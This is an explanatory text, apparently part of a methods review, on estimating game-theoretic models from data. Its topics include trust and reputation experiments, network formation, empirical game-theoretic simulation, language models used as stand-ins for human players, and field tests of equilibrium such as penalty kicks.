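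A researcher who suspects such a division can pay people to match the answers of a particular subgroup. Krupka and Weber mention a study of a financial firm in which advisers and their supervisors had different norms about how to treat clients, and advisers whose perceptions did not match were less satisfied with their jobs. On the tram, a researcher could ask regular passengers to match other regulars, and inspectors to match other inspectors. If the two groups rate letting off a passenger who forgot a pass very differently, the model needs a separate norm for each.

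## Including social ties and repeated dealings

Norms can affect how people treat strangers they will never see again. People who expect to deal with each other again, or who have acquaintances in common, must also consider how their behaviour today could hurt them later. An analyst who leaves this out may conclude that people are acting out of kindness when they are trying to avoid those later consequences.

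### Trust between two people

Sociologists at Utrecht University have studied such situations with the trust game, which Raub explains in *Rational Models* (2017). A buyer first decides whether to trust a seller. If she does, the seller either honours her trust or cheats. Suppose each gets 20 without a deal and 50 from an honest one, but if the seller cheats, he gets 80 and the buyer gets nothing.

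If a buyer and seller meet only once, a seller who cares only about these payoffs will cheat. The buyer foresees this and refuses to buy, so both get 20 when they could have had 50.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the two will meet again. The buyer trusts the seller until he cheats and never afterwards. An honest seller can expect 50/(1 − w) in total. One who cheats at once gets 80, then 20 in every later round. Honesty is at least as good if

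50/(1 − w) ≥ 80 + 20w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 50 ≥ 80 − 60w, so w must be at least 1/2. In general, if the seller gets T from cheating, R from honesty and P without trust, the condition is

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Cheating gains the seller 30 now and loses him 30 in each later round. When w is 1/2, there is on average one later round, so the gain equals the expected loss.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant distrust is still an equilibrium when w is above 1/2. Raub therefore predicts only that trust and honesty become more common as w rises or cheating becomes less tempting, not that everyone becomes honest at exactly 1/2. This prediction is easier to test but weaker, since other theories could predict the same.

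### When news reaches other people

If the chance that this buyer returns is only 30%, honesty would bring the seller about 71 in total and cheating about 89, so her threat to stay away isn't enough to keep him honest. But he may have other customers. If the chance of another deal with anyone is 80%, and every later customer would hear that he had cheated and refuse to deal with him, honesty brings 250 and cheating 160. Raub notes that reliable news can replace repeat dealings entirely. The condition stays the same, except that w is now the chance of another deal with anyone.

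News of cheating doesn't have to spread every time. At 80%, the seller can expect four more deals, each worth 30 more to him if customers trust him, so he has 120 to lose. Since cheating gains him only 30, he will stay honest if at least a quarter of cheating incidents become generally known, even if no customer ever returns.

However, passing on news takes effort and mostly benefits other people, and competitors may lie. A researcher who knows that customers have friends in common still has to find out whether those customers talk about sellers. Much of the dispute among historians about the Maghribi traders is over this kind of question.

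### Control and learning

*Embedded trust* (Buskens and Raub, 2002) describes two ways acquaintances can increase trust. One is control, where the seller behaves well for fear of losing business, and the other is learning, where buyers find out what the seller is like.

Learning can create trust without any threat. According to Raub and Buskens, in *Spieltheoretische Modellierungen und empirische Anwendungen in der Soziologie*, a buyer who doesn't know a seller's motives should trust him if he is likely enough to honour her trust. With the payoffs above, the chance that he will do so must exceed 20/50, or 40%. Suppose that 20% of sellers are always honest and the rest honour trust one time in five. The chance is then 36%, so she refuses. If a friend reports an honest deal with this seller, the chance that he is always honest rises to 56%, and the chance that he will honour her trust to 64%.

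The two mechanisms can also work together, because a dishonest seller may behave well for a while to pass as honest. This can sustain trust even when both sides know which round is the last.

Raub summarises four studies that tried to separate the two mechanisms. In the first, a survey, 788 small and medium-sized Dutch firms reported on 1,252 purchases of computer hardware and software. The researchers took heavy spending on negotiation and contracts as a sign of distrust, and problems such as late delivery as a sign of an untrustworthy supplier. In the second study, 40 purchasing managers judged 348 descriptions of hypothetical purchases. In the third, 125 students compared 1,249 pairs of situations in which they might buy a used car.

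*Trust in triads* (Buskens, Raub and van der Veer, 2010) describes the fourth, a laboratory experiment. Its 72 participants played 2,160 trust games in groups of two trustors (the buyer's role) and one trustee (the seller's). Each trustor played 15 rounds with the same trustee. In half of the sessions, the trustors could see each other's games.

| Predicted effect | Survey | Purchasing managers | Car buyers | Laboratory |
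|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own good experience increases her trust | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected future dealings increase her trust | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected future dealings make the seller more honest | no | not tested | not tested | yes |
| Other buyers' good experience increases her trust | hardly or not at all | yes | yes | yes |
| Her ability to warn others increases her trust | hardly or not at all | some support | some support | no |
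| Her ability to warn others makes the seller more honest | yes | not tested | not tested | yes |

Sellers respond to the buyer's ability to warn others, but buyers hardly count on this. Buskens and colleagues suggest that buyers don't think far enough ahead to realise that the seller is considering how other buyers will react. Raub adds that the more experienced purchasing managers did seem to count on it. But the students who compared car dealers also did to some extent, so experience can't be the whole explanation. In that study, the buyer could put pressure on the dealer because they belonged to the same sports team, which may also have made the dealer seem more likeable.

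Results from other experiments conflict on whether networks help at all. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (2016) reports a null result for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Trust in triads*, Van Miltenburg, Buskens and Raub (2012) repeated and extended the laboratory study to see how experience changes behaviour. Later researchers count their study among those that found no network effect.

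Volker, Buskens and Raub (2025), in *Network Control Effects on Trust*, reanalysed the data from all the suitable experiments they could include. The experiments strongly support the prediction that people behave better when third parties can punish them. The support is weaker and less consistent where the same partners also meet repeatedly. This makes sense because a buyer who is likely enough to return can keep the seller honest with her own threat of punishment, so warning others adds little.

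People may also pay to create such a network. In *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness*, Frey, Buskens and Corten (2019) describe an experiment with 342 participants in which some groups could buy a system that showed each trustor the other's games. Either both trustors agreed to pay 20 points each, or the trustee paid 40. Honest dealing earned each player 50 points, and cheating earned a selfish trustee 100. Other groups had the system imposed on them or had none. The system increased trust and honesty, and trust rose more when participants had chosen the system.

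A field study that compares people who joined a reputation system with people who did not may therefore overestimate the system's effect if everyone had to join. Frey and colleagues also expected the system to help most when the trust problem was moderate. They varied the share of trustees who had no reason to cheat from 5% to 40% but found no such pattern.

### The price of a good reputation

Online markets let strangers learn from one another's experience. *Embedded Trust* (Buskens, Raub and van der Veer, 2008) gives the example of an eBay seller who in 2007 offered a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory for $1,900, which a buyer had to pay to somebody she had never met.

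In principle, prices show what a good record is worth. Suppose a buyer would pay $1,900 for a book from a seller who was certain to deliver, but thinks that 5% of sellers without a record keep the money and send nothing. If she doesn't mind risk, she should offer sellers without a record at most $1,805, so a good record is worth $95 on this sale. If losing this premium is the only penalty for cheating, a seller would need to expect 20 more such sales before honesty paid better than keeping both the book and the money.

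A researcher could use the price gap between established and new sellers to infer what buyers fear, but part of the gap may arise because established sellers describe their books better or pack them more carefully. A cleaner design is to sell identical goods under an established account and a new one. Ratings can also mislead if few buyers write them, which may happen because a review mainly helps other people.

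### Networks that change one tie at a time

Social ties affect behaviour, and people also choose their ties. *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust* (Raub, Frey and Buskens, 2014) combines both processes in one theoretical model. To estimate how people choose ties, sociologists often use the stochastic actor-oriented model. The statistician Tom Snijders developed it for networks recorded at two or more dates, such as friendships in a school class in autumn and spring.

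In the model, as *Stochastic Actor Oriented Model with Random Effects* (2023) explains, each person waits a random time for a chance to change their ties. Whoever's chance comes first may add one outgoing tie, drop one or change nothing. They make a logit choice among these options, and the payoff from each is a weighted sum of features of the resulting network, such as the number of ties, the number that are reciprocated, and the number that lead to a friend's friend.

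Suppose that in a group of four pupils, each tie subtracts 1.5 from a pupil's payoff, a returned tie adds 2 and a tie to a friend's friend adds 0.5. Anna and Dora name each other as friends. Ben names Anna, and Dora names Carla.

| Anna's options | Change in value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Name Ben | +0.5 | 46% |
| Change nothing | 0 | 28% |
| Drop Dora | −0.5 | 17% |
| Name Carla | −1 | 10% |

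The researcher sees only the network at each date. A computer simulates possible sequences of changes between dates and searches for the weights that best account for the observed networks.

The weights are hard to interpret directly, since their effect depends on the other options. For example, if a returned tie added 2.5 instead of 2, the chance that Anna names Ben would rise from 46% to 61%. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) uses these choice probabilities to calculate how fast any feature of the network should be changing at a given moment.

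This is a game in the sense that the value of Anna's ties depends on whom the others choose. *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014) compares the model to rational choice, because people change their ties to become more satisfied with the network. But people in the model don't look ahead. Anna responds only to the current network and doesn't consider that Carla might name her in return, much like the passenger who expects whatever happened on the last trip. *Maximum likelihood estimation for social network dynamics* (2010) adds that people in the model can't bargain or coordinate, and can't swap one friend for another in a single step.

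The model also doesn't require the network to have reached equilibrium, which is an advantage in a new school class, where friendships are still forming. As in other logit models, the weights are scaled by the precision of people's choices, so only their ratios are informative about payoffs.

### Network-formation games

Researchers who have recorded a network only once usually fit an exponential random graph model. It gives each possible network a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its counts of links, triangles and other features. Sociologists used these models long before anyone connected them with a game.

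The economist Angelo Mele connected games of network formation to exponential random graph models. In the version used in Mele and Zhu (2017), *Approximate Variational Estimation for a Model of Network Formation*, two people meet at random in each period and decide whether to have a link. They consider only their payoff from the present network, plus a random amount. Under certain conditions, a single number called the potential summarises the whole network. Whenever two people change a link, the potential changes by the same amount as their payoff. In the long run, each network's probability is proportional to exp(potential), so the networks follow an exponential random graph model.

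In an example with three colleagues, each link lowers the potential by 1 and a complete triangle adds 3. The empty network and the triangle both have a potential of 0, and each occurs 28% of the time. Each network with one link occurs 10% of the time, and each with two links 4%. Leaving the random amounts aside, the two most common networks are equilibria, because adding a link to the empty network would lower the potential by 1 and dropping one from the triangle would lower it by 2.

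*A model of inter-organizational network formation* (2021) uses this result to interpret the weights as the payoffs that firms gain from additional links. This interpretation requires assuming that the observed network comes from the long-run equilibrium, which is a strong assumption if, say, half of the firms are new.

The payoffs also depend on how far ahead people look. *Tractability and Phase Transitions in Endogenous Network Formation* (2023) proves that forward-looking players with suitable payoffs can produce any distribution of networks that short-sighted players can in the model. A single network therefore can't show whether forward-looking or short-sighted players formed it.

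Even the weights may be hard to estimate. The survey *Network Data* (2019) notes that a large network from Mele's model can look almost like one generated by a model in which links form independently, or by a mixture of such models. A researcher might then be unable to distinguish a preference for mutual friends from a general preference for links.

Predictions can also be sensitive to small estimation errors. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) studies how a network responds when people place more value on a small structure, such as a triangle. At certain values, the whole network changes abruptly. Near such a point, a small error in estimating the value could lead a researcher to predict a sparse network when a dense one would form.

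### Learning influence from votes

Researchers have also tried to estimate who influences whom when the ties are unknown. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, did this for the US Senate using only the votes. In their game, each senator adds up the other senators' votes, counting a yes as +1 and a no as −1 and multiplying each vote by a weight for that colleague. The senator votes yes if the total is above a personal threshold and no if it is below. An equilibrium is a set of votes in which every senator follows this rule.

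Honorio and Ortiz looked for games in which many of the observed votes are equilibria but few other combinations of votes are. They did this to rule out a game full of zeros, which would fit any votes. The games they found typically had between 100,000 and a million equilibria, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰ ways 100 senators can vote.

The records covered 1989 to 2010 and averaged 337 votes per session. Honorio and Ortiz tested prediction on 20 senators, because counting the equilibria for all 100 would have taken too long. In each of three sessions, their best methods gave votes not used in the estimation a higher probability than a standard statistical model without equilibrium did.

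When Honorio and Ortiz modelled all 100 senators, they found stronger influence within parties than between them, and influence between parties declined over time. In the Congress of 2007 to 2009, Barack Obama, John McCain and Hillary Clinton seemed to have little direct influence on others. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that the three senators were busy running for president. Another possible reason is that abstentions were counted as votes against, which would distort the record of anyone who was often away campaigning.

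The weights are not identified, as Honorio and Ortiz stress. Suppose senator B copies A, and C copies B. In equilibrium, all three vote yes or all three vote no. If B and C both copy A instead, the equilibria are the same. But if a lobbyist persuades B to break with A, C will follow B in the first case and stay with A in the second. Equilibrium votes can't show which will happen, however many are recorded.

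Faster methods don't remove this problem. In *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity*, Ghoshal and Honorio (2017) allow more than two actions and prove that their method needs relatively few observations even with many players. If at most five others influence each player, going from 100 players to 10,000 less than doubles the number of observations that guarantees success. But the guarantee covers the equilibria, not who influences whom. They also mention a similar study that recovered the known ideologies of US Supreme Court justices. This is encouraging, but judges with similar ideologies would vote alike even if they never influenced each other.

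### Influence or similarity

Similar people tend to associate, which sociologists call homophily, and friends often share the same surroundings. Either can look like influence between friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weight changes might conclude that one student had influenced the other.

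Researchers can use statistical controls to separate influence from similarity between friends if they record everything that affects both friendship and behaviour. Such data are expensive and rare. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that separating the two without such data requires strong assumptions.

Shalizi and Thomas also reject a popular way of detecting influence from one-sided friendships. If Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee doesn't name Pat, analysts may expect influence to run mainly from Lee to Pat, and so treat a stronger association in that direction as evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas show that this asymmetry can arise without any influence. Analysts can also mistake influence for a shared trait. If passengers in one district copy each other's fare dodging, an analyst may wrongly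 conclude that something about people from that district makes them dodge.

One approach is to follow friendships and behaviour together over time. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes how Steglich, Snijders and Pearson extended the actor-oriented model so that people can change either their ties or their behaviour. If two passengers both dodged fares before they met, their similarity can't be due to influence. If one started after they became friends, the other might have influenced them. But they may also have met on a late tram that inspectors never check, and both started dodging because of that. Researchers using the model can't rule this out unless they have recorded which trams the passengers take.

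Random assignment deals with such hidden causes. In the Utrecht experiments, participants didn't choose their partners, so similar people couldn't seek each other out. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't assign friends, but they can change the behaviour of randomly chosen people and observe those people's friends.

Suppose each passenger has one close friend on the tram line and 20% of passengers dodge the fare. Friends of dodgers dodge 60% of the time and friends of payers 10%. The operator gives free season tickets to randomly chosen passengers, who then have no fare to dodge. If influence explained the whole difference between 60% and 10%, dodging among their friends should fall from 20% to 10%. If it falls only to 16%, similarity or shared surroundings probably explain most of the difference.

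The operator still wouldn't know how the influence works. The friends may have been copying the ticket holders, or they may have lost someone who used to help them look out for inspectors. Interviews could help tell these apart.

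## Simulated play where behaviour cannot be observed

All the methods described so far need a record of what people did. A ticketing system that nobody has built has no such record, and traders who manipulate prices try not to leave one. Researchers can instead write a simulator of the situation and calculate how people with given aims would behave in it. The best-developed method for this is empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA).

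### One round of the method

The researcher picks a few strategies for each player and runs the simulator many times for each combination. The average results form a payoff table, which the researcher solves like any other game. The researcher then looks for a strategy outside the table that would do better against the solution, adds it and repeats the process.

A strategy can be a whole plan rather than a single move. In the main example that Wellman and colleagues use, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and winners pay what they bid. Each strategy is to bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of the bidder's winnings. After 10,000 simulated runs of each combination of strategies, the only equilibrium was for everyone to use 0.3, which earned each bidder 51.5 on average. A bidder who switched to 0.4 would have earned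 about 50.5, so this remained an equilibrium. But 0.3 was the lowest fraction tested, so a bidder might still gain by using a lower one.

Suppose a researcher simulates a planned tram line, and the first runs reproduce the ticket game, with its equilibrium of checks on 10% of trips and dodging on 20%. The researcher then tries a new strategy of dodging while standing by the door, ready to get off if an inspector boards. Standing costs 0.5 on every trip. When there is a check, half of these passengers get off in time, and waiting for the next tram costs them another 1. The strategy therefore costs an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 11 on a trip with a check.

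With checks on 10% of trips, standing by the door costs 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.55 on average. That is 0.45 less than paying, so the researcher adds the strategy to the table.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger pays** | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Passenger dodges** | −20, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Passenger dodges by the door** | −11, 1.5 | −0.5, 0 |

In the new equilibrium, inspectors check one trip in seven, which makes paying and standing by the door equally good for passengers. Ordinary dodging costs 2.9 on average, so nobody does it. Passengers stand by the door on 40% of trips and pay on the rest, so twice as many now travel without a ticket. Half of the dodgers get away when inspectors check, so inspectors still catch somebody on 20% of their checks. An operator who looked only at fines per check would not notice the increase in dodging.

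In the next round, the researcher might let inspectors wear plain clothes.

### Regret and the number of runs

The 0.45 that a passenger could gain in the first table's equilibrium is that passenger's regret. In general, player i's regret is the most that player could gain by switching alone:

regretᵢ(σ) = max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

The regret of a whole set of choices is the largest regret of any player. It is zero in a Nash equilibrium, and a small value means the choices are close to an equilibrium.

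The payoffs contain some error because they are averages over a limited number of runs. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove that if every payoff in the table is within ε of its true average, an equilibrium of the table has a regret of at most 2ε in the simulated game. The factor of 2 arises because the true payoff of the equilibrium strategy may be up to ε lower than the table shows, while that of the best alternative may be up to ε higher.

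The number of runs needed for each combination is roughly

c² × log(2K/δ) / (2ε²),

where c is the range of possible payoffs, K is the number of payoffs in the table, and δ is the permitted chance that some payoff is off by more than ε. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.2 in the enlarged ticket game with 95% confidence, the researcher would need about 130,000 runs of each of the six combinations.

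The rule is cautious because it allows for payoffs that vary as widely as possible. In the ticket game, chance matters only when an inspector checks a passenger by the door, so about 35,000 runs of that combination would be enough, with a single run of each of the others. Wellman and colleagues describe more refined rules that account for how much payoffs vary.

Even so, studies often fall far short of such guarantees. Tuyls and colleagues ran each combination of strategies in a simplified poker game 100 times, but calculated that they would have needed about 886,000 runs to be 95% sure of errors below 0.05. Runs can also be slow. Wellman and colleagues mention a simulated computer-manufacturing business that took seven hours of processor time per run. Adjusting for unusually high or low demand in a run reduced the number of runs needed by up to half.

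A more practical check is to resample the existing runs many times, rebuilding the table and recalculating the regret each time. Wellman and colleagues tried this on a small auction with only 20 runs per combination. Even a rule that accounts for how much payoffs vary guaranteed the payoffs only to within 5.6, which was too loose to be useful. Resampling gave an estimated average regret of 0.24, and the true figure was 0.01.

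With too few runs, the table may also contain equilibria that don't exist in the simulated game. Wellman and colleagues found many of these in 100 random auction games after 100 runs per combination, and fewer with more runs. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) extends the guarantee from a single equilibrium to all of a game's equilibria.

These guarantees apply only to strategies in the table, so even perfect estimates of the first ticket table would not have revealed the passenger's regret of 0.45.

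Researchers can partly automate the search for new strategies with policy-space response oracles, which Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey in *Policy Space Response Oracles*. A computer program learns by trial and error to do as well as possible against the current solution. The researcher adds the strategy it learned to the table, solves the table again and trains another program. Programs inspired by this method have beaten human experts at the video game StarCraft. A better strategy may still exist even if the search doesn't find one.

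A powerful search may find strategies that no passenger would think of. This helps find loopholes in a new fare system before it opens, but is less useful for predicting what most passengers will do.

### Bringing in observed behaviour

One way to keep the table close to real behaviour is to start with strategies people have used. Tuyls and colleagues did this for Colonel Blotto, a game people had played on Facebook. Two players each divide 100 soldiers among five battlefields. The player with more soldiers on a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. The researchers could calculate the payoffs exactly, so they did not need to simulate play. The table shows three of the eight most popular divisions, and the researchers treated the order of each division across the battlefields as random.

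| Division of soldiers | Times played | Result against the others |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 235 | always beats the third |
| 1, 32, 33, 1, 33 | 97 | always beats the first |
| 10, 10, 35, 35, 10 | 58 | beats the second 90% of the time |

If these were the only three strategies, people would play them 29%, 36% and 36% of the time in equilibrium. The actual shares were 60%, 25% and 15%. A player who always used the second division would win 74% of games against opponents who played in those proportions. Tuyls and colleagues calculate that if more successful strategies gradually spread, the shares would circle around the equilibrium without settling. The totals cannot show whether this happened on Facebook.

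People rarely used strong divisions. One of the best (37, 37, 21, 3 and 2) won 73% of the time against everything people played, but they used it only 17 times, compared with 271 times for the most popular division.

Researchers can also use observation to calibrate the simulator. In EGTA, unlike in field estimation, the researcher measures payoffs inside the simulator and calculates behaviour from them, so the results are only as accurate as the simulator. If only one in five passengers by the door got away, the strategy would cost 2.12 on average when inspectors check 10% of trips. Paying would then be better, and the original equilibrium would hold. Researchers can't learn how many passengers get away by running the simulator more times, but a fieldworker could find out by watching a few shifts.

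Sociologists are more familiar with agent-based models, in which the researcher gives simulated people rules, such as copying their neighbours, and sees what patterns emerge. In EGTA, the researcher uses the same kind of simulator but also checks whether anyone would gain by following a different rule. Wellman and colleagues argue that agent-based models are too flexible on their own, because a researcher can find rules that produce almost any outcome. For example, a researcher can get 40% of simulated passengers to stand by the door by programming 40% of them to do so.

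The pioneers of agent-based modelling deliberately avoided strict rationality and equilibrium. If fieldwork shows that passengers mostly act out of habit, a model with those habits is likely to predict next month's behaviour better than an equilibrium would. EGTA is more useful when people have the time and a strong reason to look for better strategies, as price manipulators do. A compromise is to compute a quantal response equilibrium from the simulated payoff table, since the choice of solution does not depend on the source of the payoffs.

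### Language models as simulated subjects

Some researchers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in place of people. This is attractive because a model can respond to any game that someone can describe in words.

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) starts from an experiment by the economists Arad and Rubinstein. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, someone who thinks one step ahead asks for 19, and so on. Most of the 108 students who played asked for 17 or 18. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only the rules, asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts, whereas only 12% of the students did.

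Manning and Horton then wrote ten instructions based mostly on level-k reasoning, such as one telling the model to vary between one and three steps of thinking. They searched for the mixture of instructions that best matched the students' choices. This reduced the mismatch from 2.7 to 0.3, where zero is a perfect match. In two variants of the game they had not used for fitting, the mismatch was 84% and 71% lower than for the model without instructions.

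For comparison, they tried instructions with no theory behind them. When they told the model to act as various historical figures, the best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar and hardly improved the fit. A mixture of instructions, each to always choose one particular number, matched the original data perfectly but gave the same answers in the variants, where students had chosen differently.

The next test used four new games with 955 people recruited online. The theory-based mixture reduced the mismatch by 53% to 73% compared with the model alone. In some of these games, it predicted people's choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's data did.

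Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 games by varying the permitted numbers, the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and collected usable answers for 1,490 of them, from 4,249 people. The table shows how much more probability, on average, the theory-based mixture gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did.

| Alternative | Advantage of the theory-based mixture |
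|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every option equally likely | 1.22 times |

The games were a random sample, so these averages should hold for the whole collection, which is a strength of the design. But the last row shows that the comparison models were weak. Treating every option as equally likely predicted people's choices better than the cognitive hierarchy, Nash equilibrium or GPT-4o alone. In a game with ten options, an advantage of 1.22 means giving about 12% probability to the option a person chose, instead of 10%.

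Manning and Horton also put the cognitive hierarchy model at a disadvantage. They set its average level at 1.5, about twice Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate, and did not test the version with logit errors that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend. So it is unclear whether the language model would beat the best conventional model.

A second study, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), examined how language models play without being fitted to human data. It used an existing experiment in which 411 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 computer opponents. Some opponents followed a pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves. Each of four language models then played 20 games against every opponent,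 with instructions based on those the people had received.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the opponents with fixed patterns. They found the patterns sooner, although people eventually won at a similar rate. A smaller model, GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people, and its results declined as the games went on.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues had one of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write and revise short computer programs that predicted each player's next move. The best programs predicted people's moves about as well as a neural network trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues then compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often one move followed another, and the one for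 GPT 5.1 kept a more detailed record.

The difference matters against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in turn. Each move comes up a third of the time, so counting the moves doesn't reveal the pattern, but counting which move follows which reveals it almost immediately. The program for people could also learn which replies had earned points after each pair of moves, which may be how people caught up.

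Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. The programs describe average play in one game, and expert human players might keep more detailed records too. Still, programs fitted to people predicted the language models' moves less well than programs fitted to those models did, and programs fitted to the models were likewise worse at predicting people's moves. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against treating results from simulated people as if they came from real ones.

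The two studies are compatible, because Manning and Horton also found that a model without fitted instructions was a poor substitute for people. Their results support using fitted models to make rough predictions about similar new games, for instance to decide which of several hundred possible experiments to run with real participants. They do not support estimating people's payoffs from a language model's choices.

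More capable models may even be worse substitutes in some situations. If inspectors follow a rota, simulated passengers might learn much sooner than real passengers which trams are safe, and the operator would overestimate how quickly dodging will rise. Simulating more passengers would not correct this, just as asking GPT-4o to play the shekel game a million times would not bring its answers closer to the students'.

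## Testing an estimated game model

When a game model predicts badly, the researcher has to work out which part of it failed. Experimenters have often reported that people violate Nash equilibrium. Weibull (2000) argues in *Testing game theory* that these claims are usually premature, because the experimenters knew how much money was at stake but not how much the players valued each outcome.

### Which part of the model failed

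Weibull's main example is a small version of the ultimatum game. The proposer can split 100 equally, which the responder can't refuse, or offer 10 and keep 90. The usual prediction is that the proposer will offer 10 and the responder accept.

The prediction rests on five assumptions: that the responder prefers 10 to nothing, that she acts on this preference, that the proposer knows both, that he prefers 90 to 50, and that he acts on what he knows and wants. An equal split shows only that at least one assumption is wrong. We already know the first is false for many people. If the responder would rather reject 10, and the proposer knows it, an equal split is the equilibrium outcome.

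The responder's preference can also depend on what the proposer could have done instead. Weibull cites experiments by Falk and colleagues that suggest more people would accept 10 if the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing. A researcher therefore can't measure the responder's payoffs by giving her a separate choice between 10 and nothing. Weibull guesses that most people would take the money in that separate choice.

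He suggests asking participants to rank all the ways the game could go. The researcher then shows everyone the others' rankings and asks again, repeating this until nobody changes their answer. The researcher can then look for equilibria in the game defined by the final rankings. But people who expect to play afterwards may have a reason to lie. For example, a responder who would accept an offer of 10 benefits from saying that she would reject it, if the proposer believes her.

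Equilibrium can still be refuted despite Weibull's argument, since the same preferences may have to fit several conditions. The argument also matters less where the players' aims are obvious, as in professional sport.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Rauhut and Junker compare the inspection game to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the kicker shoots, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. In equilibrium, a kicker who uses both sides must score equally often on each. A researcher can test this without estimating payoffs, as long as the players want to win.

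Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks. The table shows how often kickers scored. A kicker's "natural side" is the side he can shoot to more easily, which depends on his kicking foot.

| | Goalkeeper dives to natural side | Goalkeeper dives to other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to natural side** | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| **Kick to other side** | 95.0% | 58.3% |

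If the goalkeeper dives to the natural side with probability g, the kicker is willing to mix when

69.9g + 92.9(1 − g) = 95.0g + 58.3(1 − g),

so g is 0.58. The same reasoning for the goalkeeper implies that kickers should choose the natural side 61% of the time. In the data, goalkeepers dived to that side 58% of the time and kickers chose it 60% of the time.

Such averages can hide individual mistakes. Suppose half of the kickers score 90% of the time on the left and 70% on the right, and the other half do the reverse. If all of them use both sides equally, the average is 80% on each side, although every kicker should aim at his better side more often. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, worked out which predictions still hold when researchers pool data from different players. They could not reject equilibrium in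 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues.

Palacios-Huerta also tested 42 players separately, each with at least 30 kicks. Their success rates did not differ significantly between the two sides, and their choices did not follow a predictable order. But 30 kicks is a small sample. If a kicker scores about 80% of the time, a standard test would detect a difference between his success rates on the two sides only if it were nearly 30 percentage points.

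Walker and Wooders (2001) had found a more mixed result in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*. In ten tennis matches, servers won about equally often whether they served to the receiver's left or right, as equilibrium requires, but they switched direction too often, so a receiver could in principle have predicted some serves. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Win rates were very close to equilibrium for men and somewhat less close for women, and higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

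Researchers disagree about whether this skill carries over to other games. *Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) reports that professional footballers also played close to equilibrium in a laboratory card game. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2010) found no such skill among the professionals tested. The sports results are good evidence that experts can learn to mix well in a game they have practised for years, but they provide little evidence about passengers and ticket inspectors.

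### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

Predicting play is harder in a game for which the researcher has no data. Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison was a test of this kind, but it could not show how much better a perfect theory would have done. Some errors are unavoidable, since two people facing the same game may choose differently for reasons the researcher can't observe.

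Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure that allows for this. Suppose that a naive guess is wrong 50% of the time, a theory 35% of the time, and the best flexible model 30% of the time. The theory has removed 15 of the 20 percentage points of error that it could have removed, so

completeness = (50 − 35) / (50 − 30) = 75%.

To find the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table, which predicts that people will choose what most other people chose in the same game. They compared its predictions with those of a cognitive hierarchy model on games with three actions per player. The completeness values reported in the table are based on unrounded error rates.

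| Type of game | Error of random guess | Error of cognitive hierarchy | Error of lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 66% | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| Level-k reasoning misses the best joint outcome | 66% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| One action is much the best against random play | 66% | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The theory made fewer errors in the second group than in the first, but only because those choices were easier to predict. As the last row shows, a researcher could report that the same theory is 67% or 97% complete, depending on which games were in the experiment. The lookup table also needs many choices from each game, so it can't predict play in a new game.

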